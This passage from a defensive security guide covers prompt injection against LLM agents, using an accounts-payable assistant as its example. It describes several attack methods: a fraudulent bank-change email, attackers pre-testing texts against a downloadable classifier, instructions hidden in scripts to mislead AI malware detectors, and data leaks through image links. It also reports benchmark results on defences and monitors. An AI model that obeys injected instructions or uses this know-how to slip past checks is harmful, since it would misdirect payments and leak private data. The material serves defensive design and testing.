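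The comparison also comes from AuthorityFlow's own developers, on a benchmark they built around the attack that AuthorityFlow is meant to stop. They used official implementations or default settings for the other defences, and CaMeL's policies may not have suited the new tasks. CaMeL's developers reported more favourable results in their own evaluation on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise those results as showing that CaMeL was far more secure than tool filtering, spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their summary isn't independent either, since Ilia Shumailov is an author of both their paper and the CaMeL paper.

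Other teams' figures for agents without and with CaMeL are:

| Tested by | Model and benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, FactAuthBench | 57.64% → 2.08% | 81.94% → 39.58% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% → 0.11% | 72.46% → 40.94% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% → 0.28% | 87.68% → 71.74% |
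| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% → 0.12% | 65.01% → 25.30% |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, AgentDojo | 16.66% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% |

All three teams were promoting a rival defence, but they agree that almost no attack gets past CaMeL. They disagree about how much it reduces task completion, with drops ranging from 16 to 42 percentage points in this table. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which mainly presents a taxonomy of attacks, also found that CaMeL cut attack success on the paper's generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which checks content before the agent reads it, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so its security should hold up better if attackers rewrite their texts.

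CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on an industrial benchmark where a coordinator delegates work to four other agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, and adding policies would block some further calls. They also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it has no access to, and more tasks will fail if a developer skips this step.

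Differences in set-up can change results by more than any of these effects. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 22.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and 87.68% in tests by Guo and colleagues. The two teams used slightly different sets of tasks, but that can't explain a gap of 65 points. A company should therefore measure how a defence affects task completion on its own work instead of relying on these tables. It should also measure running time, because Li and colleagues found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

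Much of the lost work comes from asking a model to plan unfamiliar tasks in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This limit is acceptable for routine work. For example, if an accounts department handles invoices the same way every day, a developer can write the program once by hand and test it. A model then doesn't have to plan the work, though it still has to read the invoices correctly.

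### What a supplier's email may decide

For the accounts assistant, the developer could set these rules:

| Value | What may decide it | What the email may contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order number | The email, if the order exists and is still unpaid | The number |
| Amount | The purchase order | A figure to compare with it |
| Bank account | The supplier file | Nothing |
| Whether the bank details have changed | A clerk's phone call to the supplier | A true-or-false flag that holds the payment |

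A quarantined model reads each email and returns the order number, the amount and the flag. Its schema has no field for an account. The handwritten program finds the order, compares the amounts and takes the account from the supplier file.

When the bank-change email arrives, the model should set the flag to true, and the program holds the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier. If the attacker's wording tricks the model into setting the flag to false, the program pays the invoice to the real supplier's account, and the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker quotes another supplier's unpaid order, that supplier receives the money it is owed, perhaps early. If there is a false alarm, the clerk makes an unnecessary phone call. The attacker can still cause delay and extra work, but no answer from the reading model can make the program send money to the new account.

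This depends on the supplier file being trustworthy. If a program copied bank details into it from incoming mail, untrusted data would come to be treated as trusted, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found happening between agents. The file should record who entered each account and how they confirmed it, and the payment program should refuse any account without that record.

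## Combining the controls and testing the result

The accounts assistant now has a classifier, a schema, checks against company records and a rule about which accounts it may pay. Security advice usually recommends layers like these, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value lies in the attacks it stops that the other layers would miss, which its own detection rate doesn't measure.

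### When protection multiplies

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks, and the main model follows 5% of attacks when it has no classifier in front of it. If the two fail independently, the share of attacks that succeed is:

10% × 5% = 0.5%

Out of 1,000 attacks, the classifier misses 100, and the model would follow 50 without the classifier. The 0.5% figure assumes that only five attacks are in both groups. But the attacks that work on the model may also be the ones that look most like ordinary mail. If 30 of the 50 get past the classifier, 3% of attacks succeed. If all 50 get past it, 5% succeed, the same rate as without the classifier.

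A company can avoid assuming that the classifier and the model fail independently by testing the model on the attacks that the classifier missed. If the classifier missed 10% of the attacks in a test set and the model follows 5% of those, the combined success rate for that set of attacks is exactly 0.5%. Multiplying rates from separate tests of the classifier and the model is a mistake because it relies on the assumption of independence.

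Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If attacks get past the layers at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, the share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When the correlation *ρ* is zero, the combined rate is the product of the two individual rates. With individual rates of 10% and 5%, increasing *ρ* from zero to 0.3 raises the combined rate from 0.5% to 2.5%.

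### Which layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on actions that agents proposed, such as shell commands and database changes. The test set included 560 actions that a safety check should block. One check used 174 text patterns, and the others were LLM judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Missed together in the test |
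| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns and the judge work differently, and their failures overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The two judges often missed the same actions, and choosing judges from different companies made little difference. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, predicts this kind of overlap among layers that all interpret meaning.

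Patterns and judges missed too few of the same actions for Yang to claim to have proved that they fail independently. Their failures overlapped more on a collection of risky commands from another team. The patterns also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud administration, so even if they failed independently of the judges, they would only cut the number that get through by about half.

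Improving one layer may not improve the combined system. Yang added patterns for cloud systems, which cut the pattern set's own miss rate by a fifth. But any combination of three judges already stopped every action that the new patterns newly caught.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a larger gap between separate and combined results when they tested jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. They then tried six safeguards separately, including a filter for unlikely wording and a cautionary system prompt, and attack success ranged from 65% to 75%. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, but 57% of attacks succeeded with all six in place. The 14% figure is too low because each rate already includes the main model's own refusals, which are therefore counted six times.

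False alarms also accumulate. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. Adding a seventh safeguard, a classifier that screened both prompts and responses, brought the stack's refusals to 83. Twenty-three of those 83 requests had passed every safeguard when each was tested alone. The safeguards ran in sequence and some of them changed the prompt, so later ones received text that hadn't appeared in their separate tests.

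These figures are for jailbreaks on small models, and a modern payment agent may behave quite differently. They are still a good reason to test the application with all its controls in place.

### An attacker who looks for the gap

Suppose the classifier and the model fail independently, so that each new attack text has a 0.5% chance of getting past both. An attacker who sends texts at random needs 139 emails for an even chance of success. If the company uses a classifier that anyone can download, the attacker can write about 140 texts, test them on a copy and send only the 14 or so that pass. Each of those has a 5% chance of getting past the main model, so the attacker again has an even chance of success.

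An LLM can write the 140 texts cheaply, and the company sees only the 14 that passed its classifier. Once a text gets past both layers, the attacker can send variations of it to other companies with the same setup, and the 0.5% figure no longer describes the attacker's chance of success.

The attacker may do even better by learning from failures, as Nasr and colleagues' search did. The success rate also depends on the search method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a search that recombined stock sentences got past the classifier 3% of the time, while an LLM that rewrote its own requests succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A company that ran only the first attack would have multiplied by 3% instead of 19% and underestimated the risk about sixfold.

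### A rule that forbids the action

Suppose the payment software refuses any account that isn't in the supplier file. No wording of an email changes that, so the chance of paying a new account is zero after one attempt or 10,000. The classifier's 10% and the model's 5% don't affect this harm.

This holds only if the policy covers every way to move money and the software enforces it every time. If the assistant can also issue refunds and nobody wrote a rule for refund accounts, an attacker who finds that gap can use it until someone closes it. A company should therefore look for missing rules and for ways to move money that bypass enforcement, rather than try to express the rule's reliability as a percentage.

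The protection also depends on whether the rule lists what to block or what to allow. Yang's text patterns describe dangerous actions, so an attacker can get past them with a dangerous action that none of them matches. With a list of permitted accounts, the software refuses any account that isn't on it, so an omission delays honest payments instead of letting attacks through.

A sensible design uses a rule to forbid the worst harm outright and less certain controls for whatever the rule can't express. In the accounts department, the rule stops payments to strangers, and an LLM judge can check genuine suppliers' bills for odd charges, where a missed case costs a few hundred pounds.

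### Matching controls to the application

The next control to add depends on what a wrong output can do:

| Application | Harm left after a classifier and schema | Next control | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text sorter with fixed labels | The attacker gets a label they want | Stop a favourable label from skipping other checks | More items to review |
| Data extractor | A false value in the right format | Comparison with independent records | Keeping the records accurate and resolving mismatches |
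| Question-answering system with private documents | Private text reaches the wrong person | Search limited to documents the user may open, and no route to outside addresses | Maintaining permissions, and less complete answers |
| Agent that changes records or moves money | A permitted tool runs with the attacker's values | Per-call authorization, with rules about which source may supply each value | Delayed exceptions and some unfinished tasks |

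For many applications that sort text, a classifier and a schema are enough. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 customer comments a month into praise, complaints and questions, and 20 of them contain attacks. If every attack succeeds, 0.2% of the labels are wrong, which is probably fewer than the model gets wrong on its own. Each wrong label only slightly shifts a monthly chart, and few people would bother to attack the system. Even the classifier may be unnecessary, because with a 1% false positive rate it would remove about 100 harmless comments to prevent at most 20 wrong labels.

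A wrong label matters more when the application acts on it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found on the company's hosting service in March 2026, with embedded instructions that tried to manipulate its AI-based detection systems. Even if such a detector can return only a few labels, one of them is "harmless", which is the label the attacker wants. The developer can use the model's label to add checks but not to remove them, so that a script labelled harmless still goes through the other malware checks. The same precaution applies if someone later connects the comment sorter to automatic refunds.

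A data extractor that only fills in a spreadsheet can still pose a risk, because another program may later read the spreadsheet and treat its bank details as verified. The extractor should store the source of each value beside it, so that the payment software can treat an account number copied from an email differently from one that a clerk has confirmed. Where no independent record exists, staff can check a random sample, though a small sample will usually miss a single targeted fraud.

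The schema helps less in a question-answering system because the answer has to be free text. Pillar Security summarises Simon Willison's three conditions for a dangerous leak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. If the software searches only the documents that the current user may open, an injection can't show that user anything they couldn't already read. It could still send private text to the attacker, for example by making the user's browser request an image whose web address contains the text. The application should therefore block images and links that point to outside addresses.

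Filtering the model's output can also help. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter stopped every leak across 15,000 attacks. Combining several defences that relied on the model's own behaviour did not prevent all leaks, but the worst leak was much less severe than with any of them alone. The test embedded three known secrets, and a reworded paragraph from a private contract would be harder for a filter to detect.

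An agent with write access needs the most work, and its developer can start with the calls that are hardest to reverse. The accounts assistant, for example, needs authorization on payments before it needs a rule about which archive folders to search. Controls on where values come from have reduced the number of tasks agents finish, sometimes slightly and sometimes greatly, so the developer may want to reserve the strict ones for bank details and recipients.

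### Tests that measure the wrong thing

If a company tests its assistant with 43 attacks and none succeeds, the result can still be weak evidence that its controls work. Shaw (2026) shows this in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, an audit that found four faults in a benchmark for agents that use email, files and a database.

Of the 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent. The test software inserted an attack only if the description of its location exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack.

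The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what it did with the tool. In one of Shaw's scenarios, a user asks the agent to check a list of vendors against a database, and the list contains a request for the vendors' bank details in a hidden comment. The user's task also requires the database tool, so an agent that ignored the comment and did its job could count as compromised.

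The benchmark also counted a failure as a false rejection by the defence when the task needed a file that the test environment didn't contain. The software saved only overall percentages, so nobody could find these errors by reading the results.

Shaw rebuilt the test and compared the faulty measurements with the corrected ones:

| Measurement | Faulty | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks placed where the agent could read them | 4 of 43 | 43 of 43 |
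| Attack success over 258 runs | 21.7% | 1.2% |
| False rejections over 282 harmless runs | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Attack success on Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0% |

The attack success and false rejection rows each show the same recorded runs scored under two rules, so the whole difference comes from the scoring. Shaw reran the test for Llama, which read the injected text in 41 of the 43 attacks and followed it in none. As Shaw also cautions, this doesn't show that Llama is secure, because the attacks were fixed and the ones that now reached the model were subtler than the single crude attack the old software had kept reusing.

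In this audit, the faults mostly made agents look less secure than they were, but the same faults can also make an insecure agent look safe. If the old test environment had contained no attack by default, an agent that obeyed every instruction it read would have recorded 4 attack successes out of 43, or 9%. A test will also report zero if it checks for something that can't happen, such as a payment through a tool the agent doesn't have. Shaw's new software won't run such a test, and it rejects an attack placed in a file that the task never requires.

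An agent can also score well on a security test because it can't do anything. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten simple tasks. It would pay neither fraudsters nor legitimate suppliers, and Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable.

The corrected test still has weaknesses. It counts a harmless task as finished if the agent called the required tools, without checking the arguments, so a payment of the wrong amount would pass. It also reports a false rejection rate of 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence. Shaw points out that a system without a defence can't reject anything. Those failures must have another cause, and a developer should measure them before attributing failures to a new control.

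### Testing the accounts assistant

The company can test the whole application by connecting a copy of it to a fake bank. The copy should use the same model, prompts, classifier, schema and payment rules as the real application. Testers email its mailbox as an attacker would, then check the fake bank's payment queue for harmful payments.

Testers should first switch off the controls and confirm that the bank-change email puts a payment to the attacker's account in the queue, using a weaker model if necessary. If it doesn't, they need to find out whether the email never arrived, the model didn't follow the email's instructions, or the scoring missed the payment. Once the attack works, they can switch on the controls one at a time and record which one stops each attack.

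Testers also have to log whether the model read each attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attack success fell from 60% to zero as the injection moved to later steps of a task. Part of that fall came from agents that finished before they reached the injection, and those runs don't measure resistance. Anthropic avoids this problem in its browser tests by counting only the attacks the model encountered.

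The payment rule needs a separate test because a strong model may resist so many malicious emails that the rule rarely has anything to stop. Testers can bypass the model and submit harmful calls directly, such as a payment to an unlisted account or an amount in an unusual format. Yang tested every check this way, assuming that the attacker already controls the agent's output. Testers should also look for other routes to the bank, since more tests of the guarded route won't reveal an unguarded one.

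### What a credible result reports

A result for the accounts assistant should include at least the following:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows a supplier's name and a genuine order number, has a copy of the classifier, sees any replies, can't read the system prompt |
| Attempts | Share of scenarios with a successful attack after 1, 10 and 200 emails |
| Harm | Payments queued with the wrong account or amount |
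| False denials | Genuine, permitted payments that the controls blocked or held |
| Benign utility | Genuine invoices that led to the correct payment, with and without the controls |

The number of attempts and the type of application can both change a test's conclusion. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that a sandwich defence, which restates the developer's instructions after the untrusted text, had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A model's published score for coding is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle an accounts mailbox.

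Test results should also include the number of scenarios, because small tests can't distinguish good defences from each other. When Shaw added one of the defences to GPT-5.6 Terra, no attack succeeded in 43 scenarios, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.2%. Only one attack had succeeded without a defence, so the test couldn't show that the defence helped. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios for each set-up to reliably detect even a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%.

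The testers have to decide how to count a payment that the assistant refers to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as stopped and 9.8% if they didn't. In the accounts department, a referral stops the fraud only if the clerk rejects the payment. The testers should therefore include real clerks working at their normal pace, or report referrals separately.

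Finally, the test report should include the model version that answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgements, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Versions can differ a lot as judges. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. In a later run under slightly different conditions, Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but wrongly flagged 76. A company that changes its model should rerun both the attack tests and the ordinary invoices, since an update can improve one result and worsen the other.
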